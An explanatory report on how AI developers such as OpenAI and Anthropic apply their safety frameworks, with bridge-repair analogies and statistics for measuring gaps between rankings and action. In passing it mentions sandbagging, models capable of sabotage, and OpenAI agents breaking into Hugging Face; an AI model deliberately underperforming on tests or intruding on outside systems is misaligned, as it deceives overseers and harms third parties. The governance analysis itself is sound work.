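# How closely AI developers and other organisations follow their own risk rankings

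## Priority rankings, overrides and exceptions

A priority ranking is a written scheme that sets the order in which an organisation should deal with risks, projects or cases. Public agencies and companies use these schemes because they don't have the money to deal with every danger. This section covers how closely organisations follow their own rankings and rules. For example, the United States Environmental Protection Agency scores contaminated sites from 0 to 100, but its crews may or may not reach the highest-scoring sites first. Similarly, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a written rule against deploying a model with certain dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards, and its releases can be checked against that rule.

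A *documented ranking* here is a scheme, fixed before the decision in question, that orders items by stated factors. Managers could write a later list to match whatever they had done. *Allocation* is the money, staff time, computing power or place in the schedule that an item actually receives. It can differ from the ranking, as when a safety project ranks first but has only two people working on it.

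### From scores to a budget

A hypothetical roads department has forty worn bridges and enough money to repair four. Its engineers choose three factors: the condition of the bridge, the traffic it carries, and the length of the detour if it closes. They score each bridge from 0 to 10 on every factor, where 10 is the most worrying, then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The weights sum to 1, so the total also runs from 0 to 10.

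| | Condition | Traffic | Detour | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill Bridge | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ferry Bridge | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Ferry Bridge ranks above Mill Bridge with the first set of weights and below it with the second, though neither bridge has changed. The weights reflect the department's opinion about how much a crumbling pier matters compared with a long detour. The department forms that opinion once for all forty bridges.

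Engineers can't reliably tell a 6.6 from a 7.0, so a scheme like this often groups totals into tiers. Suppose every bridge at 6.5 or above goes into the top tier. If six bridges qualify and the money covers four, the department needs a tie-break, such as "worse condition first", and this seemingly minor rule can decide which bridges get funded. Under that rule, Mill Bridge goes ahead of Ferry Bridge with either set of weights.

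A *threshold rule* ties an action to a measured level, such as closing any bridge whose condition score reaches 9. It doesn't compare bridges, so applying it might close none of them or all forty. A ranking always has a top item, even when every bridge is sound, and it doesn't specify how much to spend. A department departs from its ranking when it repairs a lower-ranked bridge and leaves a higher-ranked one, and from a threshold rule when it keeps a bridge open after its score reaches 9. It can also keep that bridge open less noticeably by scoring it at 8.9. AI developers mostly publish threshold rules, so disputes about them are often about the measurement.

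### Four ways to lose a place

If Mill Bridge ranks fourth on the list, the last place the budget covers, it can still lose its repair in four ways.

A *legal mandate* is work that a law, court or regulator requires whatever its rank. For example, a court may have ordered the department to rebuild a footbridge that wheelchair users cannot cross, so the department has to pay for it even though it ranks thirtieth. The requirement comes from outside the organisation, and managers usually have some say over how to comply but little over whether to.

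An *urgent case* is work brought forward because of an incident or emergency, such as a lorry hitting a pier of the bridge ranked twenty-second. The head of operations normally makes this decision, often within hours and under authority that senior management delegated in advance.

The scheme might also bar repair money for any bridge due for replacement within five years, and Mill Bridge is due in four. That is an *exception*, a class of cases that the scheme treats differently. Whoever adopts the scheme, typically a board or senior management team, has the power to make exceptions and made this one before Mill Bridge came up. Unlike in the case of the lorry, someone who had read the whole scheme carefully could have predicted the outcome.

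Finally, the director may decide to fund Ferry Bridge instead because a hospital is about to open across the river. This is an *override*, a decision by an authorised person to depart from a ranking or rule in one case. The hospital is a good reason, and the engineers' ranking had no factor for it. But the accounts would look much the same if the director had chosen Ferry Bridge to please a local councillor.

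These categories overlap. A director who makes the same override every year has in effect created an unwritten exception, and an emergency that lasts three years has become the normal workload. The categories are still worth separating because the meaning of a low rate of agreement between the priority list and spending (the next section gives the formulas) depends on whether courts or executives caused it.

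### How AI safety frameworks work

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

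An AI developer's risk framework usually lists risk categories, sets a capability threshold for each, specifies the safeguards that a model over the threshold needs, and assigns a person or committee to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The final *release decision* is whether to deploy the model inside the company, to selected users or to the public, or to hold it back.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to a plain threshold rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the framework sorts dangers into two groups. Tracked Categories are the established ones: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Research Categories include autonomous replication and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI groups risks by how well it understands them and can test for them. A danger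 may be in the second group because nobody has a good measure of it, and it could be just as serious as those in the first.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels for the tracked risks. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and someone has to judge what is sufficient. For a model with Critical capability, the company also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

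OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Executives who also answer for revenue and competition can therefore overrule the people with the most detailed knowledge of the risk.

Applying the thresholds also requires judgement. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments rather than a single test score.

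These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its framework more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It has four thresholds, each with a plan that Anthropic intends to carry out regardless of what its competitors do. The company is considering a further update, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

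| Threshold | What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintain or improve current protections, such as filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; share threat pathways with policymakers |
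| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
| Automated research and development | Replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack testing, reports with outside review |

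Cyberattack, one of OpenAI's tracked categories, has no separate row. So two companies can test similar models but have different rules to follow.

Anthropic publishes a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plan, including that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic treats these recommendations as a guide for its work but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. As a result, crossing a threshold in version 3.4 triggers planned work and disclosure but does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI's rule for High models, on its face, does stop a release.

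Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still more acceleration.

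Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Researchers who get twice as much done in a day would not necessarily produce a gain close to that. Anthropic admits in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

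Anthropic had to apply the definition in November 2026. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company stated in a filing to investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published safety documentation finding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. The two statements are consistent because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Outside evaluators can also interpret the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

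Anthropic bases the decision on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect board members. If the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval first.

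The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means and oversees whether it has enough resources. Having one person help interpret, apply and staff the policy makes it easier to get things done, but it also makes departures from the policy harder to spot, because the officer can allow them by interpreting the policy generously, without an override.

### The same four routes in AI companies

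OpenAI covers legal requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says addresses rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document uses specific amounts of computing power to determine which models it covers. The Preparedness Framework does not, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy. Comparing a company's conduct with only its main framework will therefore miss work that the law required.

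In the clearest urgent case so far, OpenAI introduced new monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Constantin put the computing overhead at about 20%. But Astra had come close to the Critical cyber threshold at around the same time, so OpenAI may have moved some of that computing power because of the incident and some because of the rule tied to that threshold.

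Written exceptions tend to concern competitors. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In both cases the company judges what its rivals have, often with little information, so these exceptions are close to overrides.

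An override can also make a developer more cautious. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, so it was not an urgent case. It also isn't quite a typical override, because he raised the standard for a whole generation of models. Anthropic's policy already allowed it to pause in situations that its listed commitments don't cover.

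### Frameworks, roadmaps and outside rankings

People often confuse three kinds of document. A safety framework governs releases, and a developer that ignores its own framework has broken a public promise. A roadmap lists the safety projects the developer plans to carry out. An outside ranking of research topics, such as a survey in which specialists score problems by importance, shows what those specialists would fund. A developer that assigns its staff to the specialists' fifteenth choice may be making a mistake, but it hasn't departed from its own priorities.

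Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". They are public targets against which it grades itself, and it promises to try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to reach them. It says it publishes them because public targets make it harder to put off safety work, which needs help from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

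One entry in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a goal, set in February 2026, to develop an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 1, 2027, and recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. The entry is good evidence that Anthropic did the work but weaker evidence about priority, because it gives a date and no rank, and readers can't tell from a date which project Anthropic would have dropped if it had run short of people.

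## Measuring the gap between ranking and action

A ranking and an allocation are two lists of the same items, and statisticians have several formulas for comparing them with a single number. The choice of formula matters because an organisation can score well on one and badly on another in the same year.

### Rank correlation and variance explained

Suppose a team ranks five safety projects from A (most important) to E (least), then spends the most on B, followed by C, D, E and finally A. *Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ, compares each project's place in the ranking with its place in the spending. If d is the difference between those two places and n is the number of projects, then

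ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Here A falls four places and the others each rise one, so Σd² is 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, and ρ is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

*Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, compares projects in pairs. A pair is concordant if the higher-ranked project received more money and discordant if it received less.

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

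Five projects make ten pairs. A received less than each of the four projects ranked below it, but in the other six pairs the higher-ranked project received more, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Kendall's figure is easier to explain than Spearman's. It means that if two of these projects are picked at random, there is a 60% chance that the more important one received more money. Spearman's figure is lower here because squaring d gives one large difference in rank more weight than several small ones.

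If the team had spent the most on E and then followed its ranking from A down to D, both figures would be the same. This is a weakness, because neglecting the gravest risk seems much worse than overspending on the mildest. Only the order of the amounts matters, so a team that follows its ranking gets a ρ and τ of 1 whether it gives A 90% of the budget or 21%. Both formulas also assume that there are no ties. Adjusted versions allow for ties, but a scheme with three broad tiers contains little information about order.

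*Variance explained*, or R², does take account of the amounts. An analyst fits a model that predicts how much each item receives, then calculates

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the amount an item received, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average. An R² of 0.5 means that the model accounts for half the variation in spending. But R² has no direction, so an agency that gave the most to its lowest priorities, in perfectly even steps, would get an R² of 1. It also describes the whole model. Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, for instance, accounts for half the variation in spending on endangered species (on a logarithmic scale) with a model that includes the animals' size and class alongside their official priority rank. To find out what the ranking adds, an analyst has to check the sign of its coefficient and refit the model without it.

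### Match rate and lift

Many decisions come down to whether a team does an item at all. The *match rate* is then the natural measure. If a team does k items out of N,

match rate = (items done that rank in the top k) / k

Random choice would give a match rate of k/N on average, and *lift* is the match rate divided by that figure:

lift = match rate / (k/N)

Suppose a team ranks ten items, has the capacity for five, and does those ranked 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Three of these are in the top five, so the match rate is 60%, against 50% by chance, and the lift is 1.2. This is weak evidence that the ranking had any influence, because a random choice of five items would include three or more of the top five exactly half the time.

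Now suppose that item 7 was a legal mandate and item 9 was an urgent case. The team then had only three free choices among the other eight items. The top three of those eight are 1, 2 and 3, and the team did 1, 2 and 4, so two of its three free choices match (67%). A random draw would match 37.5% of them on average (3/8), so the lift rises to about 1.8. That looks better, but a random draw would do at least as well 29% of the time. With lists this short, an analyst needs several years of decisions before the figure means much.

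Taking out the mandate and the urgent case is fair, because the team had little say over them. But it also lets managers improve their figures without changing any work. If someone decides that item 4 was urgent too, the team's only remaining free choices are items 1 and 2, which both match the ranking.

| Items set aside | Free choices | Match rate | By chance | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
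| None | 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 50% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 44% | 1.7 |
| 7 and 9 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 37.5% | 1.8 |
| 4, 7 and 9 | 1, 2 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 29% | 3.5 |

The team did the same five things in every row. The match rate dips from the "7" row to the "7 and 9" row because the team then has only three free places, and item 4 is no longer in the top three. A manager can always reach 100% by calling every awkward item urgent.

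An analyst can guard against this by reporting the raw and adjusted figures together with the share of work excluded, which is two items in five if only 7 and 9 are removed. The analyst can also look for urgent cases that the team didn't work on. If item 6 involved an equally serious incident and nobody worked on it, managers were probably using "urgent" to describe work they already wanted to do.

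The match rate counts items regardless of their size. If items 1, 2 and 4 took four staff-weeks each, item 7 took eight and item 9 took twenty, only 12 of the team's 40 staff-weeks, or 30%, went to its top five priorities.

### Override rate

override rate = overrides / decisions where the ranking or rule gave an answer

If a manager signed off on doing item 4 ahead of item 3, the team made one override in three free choices, or 33%. If staff did item 4 first without sign-off because they found it more interesting, the override rate is zero, even though the work was the same. An organisation that follows its ranking closely would therefore have a low override rate, but so would one where nobody has consulted the ranking since its launch.

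The override rate is more useful alongside the match rate. One in three free choices departed from the ranking, and subtracting the override rate from that share leaves the departures that nobody authorised. Analysts should also count overrides separately by direction, because holding back a model that passed its tests is very different from releasing one that failed.

### A two-by-two table for threshold rules

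For a threshold rule, an analyst can sort every model a developer tested into four cells. Correlations and match rates don't apply because a threshold rule doesn't rank anything.

| | Developer held the model back | Developer released it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule required a hold | a | b |
| Rule did not require a hold | c | d |

The compliance rate is a/(a + b). The overall agreement rate, (a + d)/(a + b + c + d), uses all the cases but can be badly misleading. If a developer tests 20 models, two cross the threshold and it releases all 20, its conduct agrees with the rule 90% of the time, but its compliance rate is zero.

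Compliance also needs to be compared with the rate of voluntary holds, c/(c + d). A developer that holds back one of the two models over the threshold and nine of the 18 under it has a rate of 50% in both rows, so its caution doesn't seem to come from the rule.

The table is accurate only if the measurement that assigns each model to a row is accurate, and the developer usually does the measuring. With scores from thousands of bridge inspections, an analyst could look for a suspicious cluster just under the limit, but AI developers release too few models for that. The table also puts a two-day hold and a two-year hold in the same cell. Some rules permit release once safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI's does for models with High capability, so someone has to judge which models were released without adequate safeguards, and only those should go in cell b.

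### Errors in the underlying records

Every formula here is valid only if the ranking came before the decision. A manager who has already staffed five projects can write a list with those five at the top, and the match rate will be 100%. Late scores can also make an organisation look worse than it is. If a roads department repairs a dangerous bridge, the bridge's risk score might drop from 8 to 1. An analyst who compares this year's scores with last year's spending will then conclude that the department spent heavily on one of its safest bridges. Borck acknowledges a similar weakness in the species data, where the variables come from different points in time.

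Wide tiers inflate the match rate. If the team in the ten-item example had put items 1 to 8 in a single "top priority" tier, four of its five choices would count as matches, for a match rate of 80%. Random choice would also give 80%, so the lift would be 1.0, and a perfect record would raise it only to 1.25. A safety framework that lists three or four categories of catastrophic risk without ordering them is in effect one wide tier, so almost any safety project a developer picks will count as a match.

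Organisations also revise their schemes between the ranking and the decision. If the team swaps items 5 and 7 on its list a week before work begins, its match rate rises from 60% to 80%. It may have a good reason for the change, such as a new law. The analyst should calculate the match rate against both versions, and should save a copy of the original because an organisation can replace a web page without telling anyone. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so anyone judging its releases from late 2026 must check which version applied to each release.

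The two-by-two table understates compliance when a developer holds back models without announcing it. Suppose six models crossed a threshold and the developer held back four, for a compliance rate of 67%. If it announces only one of those holds, outsiders count one hold and two releases, and estimate 33%. Undisclosed breaches, such as risky use of a model inside the company, inflate the estimate.

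Some holds become public through documents written for other purposes. A recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the filing revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to file one.

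The announced cases are not a random sample either. A developer has good reason to publicise a delay that makes it look careful or its model look powerful, and less reason to publicise one that followed an embarrassing test result. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by modelling which cases are observed. Borck did this for species and found little distortion, but relied on records of animals that the government had left off its protected list. Outsiders have no such records of models that an AI developer shelved without announcing it, and nobody can observe the harm a shelved model would have done.

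### What outsiders can see at AI developers

Outside researchers can rarely see a developer's internal risk ranking or safety budget, so they use observable quantities as proxies.

Publications are the easiest to count. A researcher can sort a developer's papers into safety and other work and calculate the safety share. But developers don't publish most of their research on making models more capable, so this share probably overstates how much of their effort goes into safety. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal on scientific applications, which lowers its safety share even if its safety teams are as large as other developers'. Many of Anthropic's alignment posts appear on a separate site, so a count from its main research page misses them. Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a two-year project.

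Job posts give an earlier signal, because a company advertises a role before anyone does the work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%. The research figures don't separate safety from other research, and all of the figures count vacancies rather than staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing might lead to ten hires or to none. The research share can also fall when a company is trying to hire more researchers. If research vacancies go from 20 out of 100 to 24 out of 200, the share falls from 20% to 12%.

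The trend also depends on who selects the job posts. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reported fewer safety-relevant posts at OpenAI over a year and more at Google DeepMind. But 80,000 Hours selects roles for its job board by whether they could help someone reduce the largest risks, so its count reflects its editors' opinions as well as the companies' hiring. A complete archive avoids that problem, and the research group Epoch AI now keeps a daily one for Anthropic and OpenAI, listed in its *Leading AI companies*.

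Salaries are a poor guide to how much a company spends on a risk. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's advertisements for specialists in particular harms, at salaries in the mid-to-upper $200,000s, as a sign that the company is backing its beliefs with money. That may be true, but a hundred such hires would cost less than $30 million a year, while Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

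Headcount has a similar problem. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a fair warning about proportions, but the total depends on who is counted as a safety worker. An engineer who builds a system to monitor AI agents may work in a product team, and a member of a safety team may spend half the week preparing a launch. Changes in headcount also need a baseline. When Anthropic's chief executive moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, outsiders couldn't tell whether he had doubled the existing teams or added a tenth, because they didn't know how large those teams were.

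Computing power would be the most informative proxy, since it is the largest cost, but the available figures are mostly totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Even if OpenAI were known to use exactly 5% of its computing power for safety, that could mean anything from about 62,000 to 110,000 chips. Sources also conflict. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

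Anthropic's filing gives a better total but only a rough breakdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. An experiment on deceptive behaviour and a training run for a stronger model would both fall within that $5.93 billion. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic uses one pool of computing power for everything it does and hasn't explained how it divides that pool.

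When spending grows rapidly, it must also be clear whether a promise refers to a share of spending or an amount. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company could halve the share it spends on safety and still double the amount in a year.

*System cards*, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, come closest to the release decision. But a model held back from release may never get one, and chapter length is a poor measure of priority, because an easy automated test can fill as many pages as a difficult investigation. Dated goals, such as those in Anthropic's roadmap, show whether a promised project got done. A developer can raise its completion rate, though, by choosing easy goals or removing a failing one before its deadline.

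| Proxy | Overstates safety spending when | Understates it when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | Research on capabilities stays secret | Safety results stay internal or appear on a separate site |
| Job posts | Advertised safety roles never fill | Safety teams are already full, or sales vacancies swell the total |
| Headcount | Safety staff spend time on product launches | Engineers in other teams build safeguards |
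| Reported compute | Analysts credit general research to safety | Safety tests run inside a general training budget |
| System cards | Cheap tests take up many pages | The developer held the model back and published nothing |
| Dated goals | The developer sets easy goals | Staff do important work that nobody planned |

Similar results from several proxies are stronger evidence than a result from one, but only if the proxies' errors are independent. A boom in sales, for example, could lower the safety share of both job posts and headcount.

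### A minimum record for an auditor

An auditor with access to the company wouldn't need these proxies. A table with one row per ranked item is enough. Here are four of the ten rows for the team in the earlier example, with invented reasons and dates.

| Item and rank, fixed March 1 | Staff-weeks received by June 30 | Reason for any departure | Who decided, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | Gave way to item 4 | Head of safety, March 12 |
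| 4 | 4 | Override: another team needed the result first | Head of safety, March 12 |
| 7 | 8 | Legal mandate, with the section of the law | General counsel, March 2 |
| 9 | 20 | Urgent case, with the incident number | Head of operations, April 20 |

The list has to include the items that received nothing, or the auditor can't work out what result chance alone would have produced. The auditor also needs a dated copy of every version of the scheme and a log of the incidents that the team didn't treat as urgent. Each reason needs a date because an "urgent" label from April 20 is much more believable than one added in July, when the auditor asked.

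For a threshold rule, the company should keep a row for every model that reached testing, whether or not it was released. Each row should record the test result, the version of the rule in force, whether that version required a hold or particular safeguards, what the company did and when, and whether it told the public. An auditor can use these rows to fill in the two-by-two table, including the holds unknown to outsiders.

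None of this would be expensive. The company could keep the rows confidential and let the auditor publish only the totals. Of the columns, AI developers are most likely to lack the rank. For example, an auditor could calculate a completion rate from Anthropic's roadmap, but not a match rate.

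## The view that rankings direct the work

Many people who write safety frameworks believe that a written risk ranking changes what an organisation does. They expect managers to depart from it sometimes, usually for a good reason. On this view, a gap between a ranking and the year's spending doesn't show that managers ignored the ranking.

### How a release rule gets work done

The main argument is about a *forcing function*, something that makes people deal with a task they would otherwise put off. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes this as one of the original goals of responsible scaling policies. He helped METR develop these policies in 2023, and later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

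Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has a filter that reliably blocks such requests. Its new model has this ability, and the filter isn't ready. The company expects the model to earn $20 million a week. Two engineers are working on the filter and need 30 weeks. Twenty engineers could finish in six weeks, but they would use 120 engineer-weeks instead of 60. At $10,000 per engineer-week, the extra labour would cost $600,000, and the company would get 24 more weeks of sales, worth $480 million.

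The promise gives the head of product, who may never have thought about biological weapons, a strong reason to lend the filter team 18 engineers. Without it, the safety team would have had to argue for those engineers by pointing to an uncertain harm while customers were waiting for the model.

The same $480 million is also a reason to decide that the model doesn't have the dangerous ability after all, which would end the delay without any engineering. So the argument works only if the testers can resist pressure from the people who want the release.

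Whether the company keeps its promise also depends on how long the delay would be. If the filter would take three years however many engineers worked on it, keeping the promise would cost more than $3 billion, and the company would probably lose its lead. Its executives would then be more likely to change the promise than to keep it. A release rule should therefore work best when the safeguard is difficult but achievable.

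### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic says its policy worked this way for ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards against theft of its models and against their use in making chemical or biological weapons. The May 2025 version of the policy required these safeguards before Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed the relevant threshold, although another clause allowed interim measures if they weren't ready. The company activated the safeguards that month. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave the example of classifiers, automated filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

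Karnofsky explains that the policy helped different departments work together. Researchers could develop a classifier by themselves, but many other people had to help before it protected anything. Engineers had to build it into Anthropic's products and keep it cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they knew the company had already decided to do this work, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse in these areas without something very like the policy.

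Karnofsky's account of security is less favourable. The policy led Anthropic to work hard on preventing theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of this effort went into limiting how fast data can leave its network. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, the policy did direct people's work, though it may have directed them to the wrong tasks.

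Many people understood the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time available without slowing or pausing development, potentially for years. The work lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in the 2026 rewrite.

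The contrast between the two levels is better evidence than Anthropic's general claim of success. The company's concern about safety was much the same in both cases, but it responded very differently to an achievable requirement and an unachievable one. That difference would be expected if the argument is right, although the comparison relies on one insider's memory.

### Goals with a date but no release condition

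Anthropic hopes for a similar effect from the public goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced with the rewrite. All full-time employees can read the complete roadmap, and the public version omits some details.

The pressure is weaker because no release depends on meeting a goal. If the company in the earlier example had only promised to finish its filter by July 1, it could start selling the model in May and earn its $20 million a week whether or not the filter was finished. The head of product would then have no commercial reason to lend the filter team staff.

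The remaining pressure is social. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic misses a goal, the company will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed, and performance reviews will reflect it. He accepts that this is a weaker incentive than the risk of having to stop training new models. But he thinks the old policy worked mainly because employees knew their leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who put it at risk would meet resistance. He also expects specific, realistic goals to motivate people better, much as a runner may go faster chasing a personal best than a world record. He says he can't be confident the roadmap will work.

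Also, a missed deadline embarrasses a company only if somebody notices. Customers notice when a model isn't released, but few people will check whether a security project met its deadline. Anthropic can also move deadlines. In May 2026 it postponed one security project from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on another. It published its reason, and the decision may have been right, but no model release had to wait for either project.

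In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap. This would partly make up for the missing release condition, because each goal would have people assigned to it even if nobody outside the safety teams had a reason to provide them.

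### Conditions on training

OpenAI has added conditions at stages before release. A release rule mainly affects the people who sell a model, while a rule about training also affects the researchers who build it. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy.

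In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run on a frontier model. By November, the company was describing a safety review that a model must pass before advancing to each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* claims that these requirements slow the company's releases, citing its training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company held back.

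If the claim is true, the reviews are more than a formality. But when a review takes weeks, outsiders can't tell whether staff are fixing a serious fault or filling in forms. OpenAI also introduced the new requirements after a serious incident, so fear of another one may have slowed its releases as much as the reviews did.

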